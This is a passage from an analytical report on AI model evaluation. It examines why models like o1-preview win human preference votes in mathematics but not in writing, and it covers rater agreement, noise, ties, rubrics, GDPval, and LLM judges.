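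The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 on the quality of prompted AI writing. The general readers' preference for the AI was still statistically clear because there were hundreds of them, and a large enough sample can reveal even a slight shared preference.

The trained writers' higher agreement doesn't make their verdict right for every purpose. They had trained in similar programmes and may have absorbed the same standards there. A literary magazine editor might reasonably want those standards, but a company that writes for the public might not. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) explains its use of both kinds of judge by noting that expert writers don't always represent the people who will read the text.

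## Why can a model win in mathematics and not in writing?

OpenAI's trainers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics but not in some language tasks. A good explanation of that split should also fit other people's votes on other models, which don't all agree.

### How general is the split?

In the same month, Arena users ranked o1-preview first in every category. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported this but warned that the model had just under 3,000 votes. In mathematics, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini both scored over 1,360, well above every other model. The overall lead was narrower. Scale AI reported scores of 1,355 for o1-preview and 1,324 for the latest version of GPT-4o, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 54%.

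o1-preview's first place in creative writing probably rested on very few votes. That category accounts for about 16% of Arena's votes today. If the share was similar in 2024, fewer than 500 votes decided o1-preview's score in it. In one current category, Arena gives a margin of 19 points either way for a model with 1,022 votes, which suggests about 27 points for 500 votes. Under the ranking rule that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model shares first place with every rival whose interval overlaps its own. Voters could therefore have been evenly divided between o1-preview and GPT-4o, or even have leaned slightly towards GPT-4o, and o1-preview would still have ranked first.

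Later votes suggest that Arena users prefer o1-preview's creative writing to that of GPT-4o's May and August 2024 versions. In November 2026, o1-preview ranked 169th in that category, while the two GPT-4o versions ranked 203rd and 216th. Scale AI's private tests also suggest that o1-preview was not simply weak at language. It came first for fluency in Spanish, ahead of GPT-4o, and first for following precise instructions, on prompts that included text generation and brainstorming. Neither test measures how moving or natural a text is, so a model could lead both and still write a stiff birthday message.

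OpenAI's next big release, GPT-4.5 (February 2025), showed no split between mathematics and writing. It is a larger model that answers without reasoning first. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported that it led in both mathematics and creative writing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), human testers preferred it to GPT-4o in each of three classes of query, with win rates of 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2%. A class can mix many kinds of request, so these win rates could still hide a weakness in one of them, such as editing.

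Jung and colleagues compared the ranking of models in each category with the overall ranking, using Arena's data from April to July 2025. Their measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Three categories had correlations above 0.93: applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. The lowest were data processing and analysis (0.60), web front ends (0.70) and quick facts (0.76). With 53 models, a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about six places at a correlation of 0.93 and about 14 at 0.60.

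Fiction was not among the three categories with the lowest correlations, so its correlation with the overall ranking was at least 0.76. That is higher than the correlations for two technical categories. Some of the spread is also due to chance, since categories with few votes give noisier rankings and, among dozens of categories, a few will look unusual by luck.

But the shift in data processing was large. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues had a language model suggest why voters preferred the winning answers, and its suggestions were correctness and precision with structured data. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because a language model asked why an answer won will give a reason whether or not the voter had it in mind.

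### Category rankings in late 2026

The split also appears in individual models. The table shows where several models stood on Arena's overall, mathematics and creative-writing leaderboards on 22 November 2026.

| Model | Overall (427 models) | Mathematics (410) | Creative writing (425) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 96 | 160 | 71 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March 2025 | 101 | 167 | 92 |
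| GPT-5.2, high effort | 108 | 74 | 145 |
| o3 | 119 | 90 | 149 |
| o1-preview | 188 | 191 | 169 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 236 | 253 | 203 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 251 | 251 | 216 |

GPT-5.2 ranks 86 places above GPT-4.5 in mathematics and 74 places below it in creative writing. The two models are only 12 places apart overall, so the overall ranking alone would make them seem nearly interchangeable.

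The mathematics and creative writing leaderboards differ much less at the top. Of the 15 highest entries in mathematics, 11 are also among the 15 highest in creative writing. The remaining differences are small in terms of votes. Claude Fable 5.2 trails Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 28 points in mathematics, for an expected win rate of 46%, and leads it by four in creative writing, for an expected win rate of just under 51%. The four-point lead is unsteady, since it was nine points on Arena two days earlier.

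Some models still do much better at one kind of technical work than at the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked 14th in mathematics and outside the top 15 both overall and in creative writing, but on 4 December it led Arena's leaderboard for building web pages by 18 points.

A model can also lose its lead in a category. MiniMax-M1 led in mathematics in the 2025 data and won 95% of its votes on algebra questions. By November 2026 it ranked 208th in mathematics and 214th overall, so it had lost most of its particular advantage in mathematics. New models don't fully explain the fall, because two others from the 2025 data, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, now rank above it in mathematics. Its first place was based on only 168 decisive votes and on plain win rates, which don't adjust for the strength of opponents.

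### What each explanation predicts

Five explanations could account for a model winning by a large margin in mathematics but not in writing. They imply different win rates in writing, and the most useful way to tell them apart is whether that rate can fall below 50%.

| Explanation | Predicted win rate in writing | Can it produce a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning helps mainly where steps can be checked | About 50% | No |
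| Reasoning training changes the prose | Above or below 50%, depending on whether raters like the change | Yes |
| Easy prompts leave no room to improve | About 50%, often with many ties | No |
| Different people judge by different standards | Depends on who votes | Yes |
| Random votes hide a real advantage | Between 50% and the true figure | No |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, a model's reasoning might not improve its writing, and the model might also pick up a habit that readers dislike.

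### Reasoning and checkable steps

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to find out where these steps help. Each comparison was between a model told to reason step by step and one told to answer at once. The steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

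The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

They explain this by splitting a problem into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, such as solving them. Step-by-step reasoning helped mostly with execution. A condolence letter also needs planning, but it has no step like carrying a digit or solving for x, where one slip ruins the result and writing down each step prevents slips.

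One of their tests came closer to open-ended writing. They told models to plan a long answer before giving it, then showed only the final answer to an LLM judge. Planning helped only slightly, although the test included some mathematics.

This work fits OpenAI's result, but it is about instructions in a prompt. A model trained for months to reason may learn skills that an instruction can't bring out. Most of the datasets also used multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and all but a few measured accuracy rather than preference.

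Arena's leaderboards allow a more direct test because they list some models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The table gives the ranks for 11 such pairs on 22 November 2026.

| Model | Mathematics, off → on | Creative writing, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 113 → 93 | 63 → 57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 166 → 136 | 95 → 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 186 → 165 | 141 → 120 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 210 → 192 | 157 → 127 |
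| Grok 4.1 | 121 → 98 | 80 → 85 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 130 → 151 | 151 → 148 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 148 → 145 | 140 → 113 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 154 → 135 | 102 → 134 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 123 → 117 | 117 → 132 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 200 → 204 | 185 → 206 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 185 → 184 | 168 → 222 |

With reasoning on, nine of the 11 models rank higher in mathematics and six in creative writing. The median gain is 18 places in mathematics and three in writing. That roughly fits the explanation, but the results vary widely by developer. All four Claude models improved in both categories, while only two of the other seven improved in writing.

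The evidence gets weaker if it includes pairs that developers released as separate "thinking" and "instruct" models. In four such pairs, three from Qwen and one from Olmo, the thinking version ranks higher in mathematics only once and in writing only once. Many ranks are also separated by small score differences, so a move of five or ten places may be chance.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 can also be compared with V3, since the two share a base model. R1 now ranks 101 places above the original V3 in mathematics and 30 places above it in creative writing. Readers in the short-story study leaned towards V3, though not clearly, so it is uncertain whether reasoning training helped R1's fiction. DeepSeek's March 2025 update moved V3 above R1 in creative writing (135th against 160th) but left it 60 places below R1 in mathematics.

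A model can get better at mathematics without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the 2024 AIME problems without reasoning first, about four times as many as GPT-4o's 9.3%, though o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87.3%. In OpenAI's case, a larger model improved on all kinds of tasks, while reasoning training brought a much bigger gain, mostly in technical work. Size may not explain all of GPT-4.5's improvement, because OpenAI also trained it to pick up on what users want and feel.

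### Changes in prose style

Reasoning training could also make a model's writing better or worse to read. In its post on o1, OpenAI said users don't see the model's full reasoning, so the company taught the model to repeat useful ideas from that reasoning in the answer. Someone checking a proof would want those ideas, but including them might make a personal letter sound like a report. OpenAI has not published a test of this.

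Many people described GPT-5 as "colder" than GPT-4o when it became ChatGPT's default model. On average, the blinded readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* did not share that view. Of the surface features the researchers measured, sentence length correlated most strongly with readers' preferences (−0.59), and readers tended to prefer shorter sentences. GPT-5 wrote shorter sentences than GPT-4o, which probably helped it if sentence length affected the votes.

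Style may depend more on training than on how long a model reasons before answering. In the same study, raising GPT-5's reasoning from about 7,800 tokens per story to about 11,600 changed its share of readers' votes by 2.9 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

Qwen3-235B-A22B best fits the idea that reasoning can harm prose. Turning reasoning on changed its rank by one place in mathematics but lowered it by 54 places in creative writing. Arena's voters may have disliked how its answers read, but they could equally have disliked something else, such as stories that strayed from the request.

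However, reasoning does not have to harm a model's writing. On Arena's creative-writing leaderboard, 13 of the top 15 entries ran at an effort setting labelled "high" or above. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th at high effort and 15th without that label. Any damage to style in 2024 was therefore specific to particular models, and later developers seem to have avoided it.

Riley Goodside, who tested o1-preview for Scale AI, noticed that the model also tended to ignore instructions about how to solve a problem, even emphatic ones. Ignoring them does little harm in mathematics if the answer is right, but it matters in writing, for example when an author asks for an edit that leaves the dialogue unchanged. This was one tester's impression, and the same model ranked first in Scale AI's instruction-following test, so the problem may be limited to instructions about method.

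### Easy prompts

Raters can't tell which model is better from a request that both handle perfectly. If OpenAI's writing prompts were easier than its mathematics prompts, o1-preview's win rate would be closer to 50% in writing than in mathematics, even if it were the better model at both.

Some Arena data fit this. The ranking for quick facts had the third-lowest correlation with the overall ranking, as expected if most models answer such questions equally well and something other than ability decides the votes. But the rankings for data processing and web front ends had even lower correlations, and Jung and colleagues describe the data-processing tasks that Claude won as complex. So an unusual ranking doesn't by itself show that the prompts were easy.

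Mathematics prompts on Arena are often easy too. Both answers were correct in about two thirds of the pairs that Jung and colleagues checked. Easy prompts could explain the split only if writing prompts were even easier, and OpenAI described all its prompts as challenging. Also, two models can both get a sum right, but it is unclear what a perfect answer to a writing prompt would be, since a text such as a farewell speech can nearly always be improved.

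Easy prompts don't necessarily produce ties. Arena users usually chose a winner even when the prompt was only a greeting. When two answers are equally good, voters may choose by length, warmth or habit, and the model with more of what they like will win. An easy prompt by itself should give each model a win rate of about 50%, but small preferences have more influence on easy prompts and can push one model's rate below 50%.

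### Different raters

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers and general readers reached opposite verdicts on the same kind of AI writing. Changing the raters can therefore turn a win into a loss, even for the same texts.

This could explain why OpenAI's trainers and Arena's users disagreed about o1-preview. OpenAI paid its trainers to judge answers to prompts it had chosen, while Arena's visitors judged answers to their own requests. But the prompts differed as well as the raters, and the opponent may have too. Arena's figures from September 2024 compare o1-preview with the newest GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI did not specify which version its trainers saw. The version matters because, in Arena's creative writing ranking, the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o is 77 places above o1-preview, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is 47 places below it.

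OpenAI's trainers preferred o1-preview in mathematics but not in writing. A difference between two groups of raters can't, on its own, explain this split within one group. Either the same trainers wanted different things from a proof and a letter, which would be reasonable, or OpenAI gave the two kinds of task to different trainers. OpenAI doesn't say which in its post.

The mathematics verdict has better outside support. Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, a page of test results from a research organisation, lists scores of 82% for o1-preview and 51% for GPT-4o on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The trainers, whoever they were, preferred the model that was more often right.

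### How random votes shrink a lead

Noise can make one model's real advantage look smaller. Suppose that raters voting carefully would prefer model A in a share w of comparisons, but that each vote has a chance e of flipping to the other model at random. A then receives two kinds of votes: those it deserved and kept, w × (1 − e), and those it gained by accident from B, (1 − w) × e. Adding the two and rearranging gives:

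observed win rate = 0.5 + (w − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

Flipping a fraction e of the votes multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. A true win rate of 80% is 30 points above 50%. If 10% of votes flip, 24 of those points remain and the observed win rate is 74%. If 35% flip, nine points remain and the observed win rate is 59%.

A rater who votes at random still picks the right model half the time, so a flip rate of 35% means that 70% of votes are random.

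| Votes flipped | Equivalent share of coin tosses | True win rate 80% | True win rate 60% | True win rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 58% | 42% |
| 20% | 40% | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| 35% | 70% | 59% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every column moves towards 50% without crossing it. Random flips can turn a clear win into a near-tie but not into a loss, because even if every vote were a coin toss, the votes would split evenly.

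If a model gave the better answer in 80% of comparisons in both mathematics and writing, but raters made errors 10% of the time in mathematics and 35% in writing, it would win 74% of comparisons in mathematics and 59% in writing. This would look like a difference in ability although there was none. Hiding the model's advantage almost completely would take far more noise, since about 93% of the votes would have to be random to lower its win rate to 52%.

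Ties have the same effect when each counts as half a win. If a share t of votes are ties, the win rate's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − t. Arena's scores fit this formula fairly closely. On one recent ranking, about a quarter of the votes were ties, and the gap between the leader and a model in ninth or tenth place was 36 points without ties and 29 with them, compared with the formula's prediction of about 27.

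The true win rate can be estimated from the observed one and the agreement between raters, but the estimate is unreliable when agreement is low. If every pair has one better answer and all raters err independently at the same rate e, then 1 − 2e equals √(2 × agreement − 1), and dividing the observed margin above 50% by this factor gives the true margin. With 73% agreement the factor is 0.68, so an observed win rate of 70% implies a true one of about 79%. Readers in the short-story study chose the same story 51.9% of the time, which gives a factor of about 0.19. GPT-5's 60% of the vote would then imply a true win rate slightly above 100%, which is impossible. The agreement figure is too imprecise for this correction, and in many pairs probably neither story was better.

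### A tie or a loss?

OpenAI's words "not preferred" could mean a tie or a loss, and the explanations above fare very differently depending on which it was.

If the trainers were evenly divided, reasoning may have added nothing, the prompts may have been too easy, or noise may have hidden a modest advantage. A small sample would make the noise explanation more likely. With a true win rate of 80%, a flip rate of 35% and 100 votes, the 95% interval for the observed win rate runs from about 49% to 69%, so an analyst would report no significant preference.

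A near-tie can also come from people who consistently want opposite things. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes on political and historical questions on Arena where one answer took a side and the other set out several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of them, with an interval from 44% to 65%. Some voters may have wanted a position and others a range of views, so the result doesn't show that voters were indifferent or careless.

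If o1-preview lost, random noise is a poor explanation. Chance can reverse the result in a small sample. With an expected win rate of 59% and 60 votes, the better model would get fewer than half the votes about 6% of the time. More votes would make this less likely. A loss that persists as votes are added requires errors that hurt the losing model more than its opponent, or raters who actually prefer the opponent.

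Biased rater errors can make the better model lose even when it is well ahead. Suppose model A writes the better answer in 60% of pairs, but raters reject that answer in 30% of those pairs because its style is plain. If they wrongly reject model B in only 10% of the pairs it should win, A gets 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 46% of the votes. Rejecting an answer for its plain style is a mistake if raters are judging whether an edited contract keeps its meaning, but perhaps not if they are judging a wedding toast.

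The accounts of OpenAI's chart suggest that both readings are partly right. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reported that the trainers preferred GPT-4o in personal writing, which is a loss for o1-preview. AI Sidequest reported that o1-preview was "no better" at editing, which is closer to a tie and could be due to noise or easy prompts. In personal writing, it is more likely that o1-preview wrote in a way the trainers liked less, or that something unrelated to the quality of the writing swayed them. Arena's voters later ranked o1-preview's creative writing above that of both 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so if the trainers' verdict reflected a real weakness, it probably mattered more in a personal letter than in a story.

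## What makes a comparison more reliable?

Each way of making votes more reliable fixes one kind of problem. Adding raters averages out individual mistakes but doesn't remove a bias they share. A rubric, or written list of criteria, gets raters to answer the same question, but it can leave out what readers care about. If raters disagree mainly because an instruction is vague, tripling their number triples the cost and leaves most of the disagreement in place.

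### Several raters per item

Take three raters who each pick the better answer 75% of the time and who err independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4%

The same calculation for five raters gives 89.6%. Going from one rater to three adds about nine percentage points, and going from three to five adds about five more, though each extra rater costs as much as the first.

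The gain is much smaller if raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in one pair out of five, the wrong answer sounds so confident that only 25% of raters choose the right one, while 87.5% choose correctly on the other pairs. Each rater is still right 75% of the time overall.

| Number of raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
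| 3 | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 80.0% |

On the misleading pairs, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. It is right 16% of the time with three raters and 10% with five. This would not show up as a low agreement rate, because two raters who share the weakness agree more often (75% of the time) than two whose errors are independent (62.5%).

Collecting repeated votes on the same prompt is also inefficient if the organiser only wants a win rate. Suppose the organiser can collect 3,000 votes comparing two models, and 80% of raters prefer model A on half of the prompts while 20% do on the other half. One vote on each of 3,000 prompts gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Three votes on each of 1,000 prompts give 2.3 points, because the result then depends on a smaller sample of prompts. Repeated votes are more useful for training data,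 where the verdict on each item matters, and measuring agreement between raters requires some of them. One compromise is to send most prompts to a single rater and a random tenth to three or more.

### Ties and strength scales

Tie options and strength scales keep weak preferences from counting as much as strong ones, and this can change which model wins. If raters find model A slightly better in 60 pairs and model B much better in 40, A wins 60% of the votes. But B wins if a strong preference counts more than 1.5 times as much as a slight one. The votes don't show how much more a strong preference should count, so the number of votes at each strength is more informative than an average.

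*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* evaluated its models only on pairs that participants had called "much better", after its retest showed that "slightly better" verdicts were unreliable. This left 291 of the 673 verdicts that named a winner. The remaining labels are more reliable, but results on them reveal little about close calls. OpenAI's summarization team got a better reward model by keeping its low-confidence votes, so giving weak votes less weight may be better than dropping them.

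### Clearer instructions and rubrics

Raters who interpret an instruction differently will keep disagreeing even if more of them vote. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports on political texts from 14 published studies, classified by hand and with 13 language models. Clarifying a vague set of coding rules increased agreement among the people and between people and models. Classifying a text is simpler than comparing two answers, but a word like "helpful" is at least as open to interpretation as those rules were.

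A second round of rating can help too. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites SummEval, a collection of scored summaries, where agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, rose from 0.413 in the first round to 0.713 in the second. Kappa can't show whether the experts corrected careless mistakes or moved towards their colleagues' opinions.

Rubrics go further by replacing one broad verdict with many narrow ones. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three experts checked each piece of work against a list of criteria without knowing which model had produced it. They gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time (kappa 0.996). The criteria were facts such as a computed value, a tolerance or a required field, which leave competent graders little room to disagree.

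Rubrics can also help a language model judge more like experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) found that a model assessing health advice agreed more closely with medical experts when it used a tree of yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.787) than when it used general principles (kappa 0.431).

Giving raters a shared rubric moves some of their disagreement to an earlier stage, when someone decides what to include in the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two experts' lists for the same case differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. When people graded answers to such cases, two graders' scores fell within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time. A team that gives every rater the same finished rubric won't see how much experts differ on what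 it should contain.

Rubrics help less with tone. In *MATRI* (2026), three maternal-health experts scored a chatbot's answers and agreed little on communication quality, even though the researchers had defined it as a separate dimension. In Spangher and colleagues' data, rubrics also missed much of what predicted readers' upvotes on stories. An organiser who scores stories by rubric alone may get consistent scores for the wrong qualities. Asking for an overall preference as well as the rubric scores would at least show how often the two disagree.

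### Professionals judging work from their own occupation

Expertise is expensive, as OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) illustrates. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created them from real work, including spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

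OpenAI used 220 of these tasks for its main comparison. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and gave written reasons. They usually compared a model's work with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI sampled every model three times per task and gave each sample to three graders, for a total of 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of professional time per model.

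Hiding the labels did not fully conceal which model wrote each answer. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

Even professionals often disagreed. The paper gives full credit when two graders reach the same verdict and half credit when one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Human graders scored 70.8% on this measure, while picking win, tie or loss at random would score about 56%.

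Agreement between graders also rises when one side loses most of the comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who voted against it at random 87.5% of the time, without reading its answers, would agree 78% of the time if neither declared ties. The paper reports no chance-corrected figure, on the grounds that kappa and alpha are less suited to its ordered verdicts. But alpha can account for that order by treating a tie as halfway between a win for one side and a win for the other, as Song and colleagues did.

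GDPval's experts weighed accuracy, structure, style and relevance in one verdict, while *MKA*'s experts checked one fact at a time, so the gap between 70.8% here and 99.8% in *MKA* doesn't mean that GDPval's experts were worse. GDPval's verdicts also combine qualities that should be judged separately when comparing reasoning with writing. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, winning or tying 47.6% of the time, and was strongest on layout and formatting, whereas GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 46% of the time on PDFs but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Plain text leaves less room for design, which may explain the reversal, but different occupations also produce different kinds of file.

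A win rate counts all losses equally, even though they vary in severity and other experts may disagree with some of them. In a follow-up, new experts rated work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. They most often called it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", and in 23% of cases they thought the model's work was better.

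OpenAI's later scores are much higher:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Human experts |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | Human experts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not stated |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* says its figure comes from expert human judges. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the source of the last four rows, doesn't say who the graders were. A tie also counts as a full success in these scores. If 20% of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60%, not 50%.

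In more recent GDPval results, language models do the grading. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs an adaptation called GDPval-AA, in which a panel of LLM judges compares the work in pairs (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports only this version, with 1,748 Elo points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, gives no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that it would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Readers of a recent "GDPval" score therefore need to check whether professionals or models graded the work.

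### Search, code execution and AI help

Tools can help raters correct factual errors but not settle differences of taste. Their benefit also depends on how raters use them. Raters overrode web search results in *In Crowd Veritas* and relied on weak tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment. GDPval's graders had reference files and over an hour, but few voting sites could provide both.

Help from another AI carries a different risk, because a persuasive mistake can mislead a rater who would otherwise have been right. Explanations did not visibly help Zhu and colleagues' students, but a critique that points out faults might do better. Simple arithmetic shows what it would have to achieve. Say a rater is right 75% of the time alone, the AI's critique is right 90% of the time, and the rater always follows it:

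- The critique corrects the rater in 0.25 × 0.90, or 22.5%, of pairs.
- It misleads the rater in 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5%, of pairs.

Following a critique raises a single rater's accuracy from 75% to 90%. But if five raters all follow the same critique, their majority is also right 90% of the time, about the same as five independent raters without it (89.6%). Because the raters are no longer independent, their near-perfect agreement shows only that they trust the critique. An organiser can detect this by showing the critique to a random half of the raters on items with known answers, including some where the critique is wrong.

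Nakamura and colleagues propose a way to use AI without showing raters its verdict. Several language models label every text, and people review the texts on which the models disagree. In their study, people also disagreed more often on these texts than on the others. The method saves effort but misses errors that all the models share, so people would still need to check a random sample of the texts the models agree on.

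### Language models as judges

One person's vote reflects that person's slips and quirks, most of which cancel out in a large majority. An LLM judge can therefore match a human majority more often than two people match each other, without understanding persuasion better than people do. In Bamberger and colleagues' study of arguments about plastics, the judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time, while two people matched each other 56.0% of the time.

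A fairer comparison measures how often one person agrees with the same majority. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, one person would match the majority about 67% of the time, only five points less often than the judge. The judge would agree with a single person about 58% of the time, about as often as another person would.

A judge can agree with the majority of people and still be wrong. If people choose the longer answer in 72% of pairs, a program that only counts words will match them 72% of the time. A judge trained on human votes can also learn people's tendency to favor answers that are confident but wrong, which will raise its agreement with them. Only an outside check, such as an answer key or a measured effect on readers, can show that the judge and the people are both right.

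How closely judges follow people depends heavily on the question:

| Source | What they judged | People with people | LLM judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether work meets a factual criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
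| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer users strongly preferred | 73.9% (same person after three days) | 59.6% |

The judge in *MKA* did well on explicit factual criteria, and its kappa of 0.911 shows that chance explains little of the agreement. But a judge isn't always a good substitute for human graders, even on factual questions. In *MATRI*, the judge agreed with the experts on correctness less than the experts agreed with one another. The business study's judge was also 6.4 percentage points more generous than human graders, which would matter much more for a pass mark than for a ranking.

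LLM judges disagree with people most clearly when the answer depends on who is asking. With ordinary instructions, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%, and otherwise rated them about the same. LLM judges chose the personalized answer far more often, even when they had the same details. A model that the researchers trained on other participants' votes predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, so the participants' choices were at least partly predictable. The gap can be even wider for fiction, as with the judge that chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs.

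Judges are also inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the same conversations. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On a separate task, spotting summaries that contradict their source, they compared a single run with the majority of three and with a setting that removes randomness:

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three runs | No randomness |
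|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Removing randomness from a model judge makes its verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. Taking the majority vote of repeated runs raises accuracy by only one to three points. Three independent judges that were each right 69.8% of the time would be right about 78% of the time by majority vote, so repeated runs of one model evidently share most of their errors. Judges from different developers might share fewer.

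A model used as a judge may also favour answers from related models. GDPval's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models. Song and colleagues used a judge from a different developer than the model they were testing, which removes the most obvious source of this bias but not any preferences that models from different developers share.

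### What a published comparison should report

Many studies omit even a basic analysis of agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a 2021 survey in which only 18% of 135 papers included one. Organisers could publish more with little extra work, since they already hold most of the data.

Readers need to know who the raters were, what question they answered, and how much time and which tools they had. They also need the number of prompts in each domain and, where privacy allows, the prompts themselves, because wording alone can reverse a result. Itzhak and colleagues had LLM judges compare two models' code from a beginner's point of view. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons on the original prompts, 6% after the researchers reworded the prompts without personalizing them, and 77% after they rewrote the prompts to suit a beginner.

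A report should list wins, losses and ties separately, and split ties into "both good" and "both bad" if the ballot allowed it, so that readers can apply their own rule for ties. It should give the agreement rate for all votes, including those the organiser later filtered out, along with a chance-corrected figure for each domain. If an LLM did some of the judging, the report should break down its agreement with people in the same way and show how often people agreed with each other on the same items.

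An organiser can show how far style could explain a result by publishing the average length and formatting of each model's answers, and win rates with and without style control. Style control makes more sense for a proof than for a poem, so applying the same adjustment to every domain could make the results less informative.

Finally, each domain needs its own confidence interval. A study with 2,400 votes has an overall margin of error of about two points, but splitting the votes equally among 12 domains leaves 200 in each and a margin of about seven points. A model that wins 55% of comparisons in mathematics and 47% in editing may therefore not be clearly ahead in mathematics or behind in editing. The margins should also account for raters and prompts that appear more than once.
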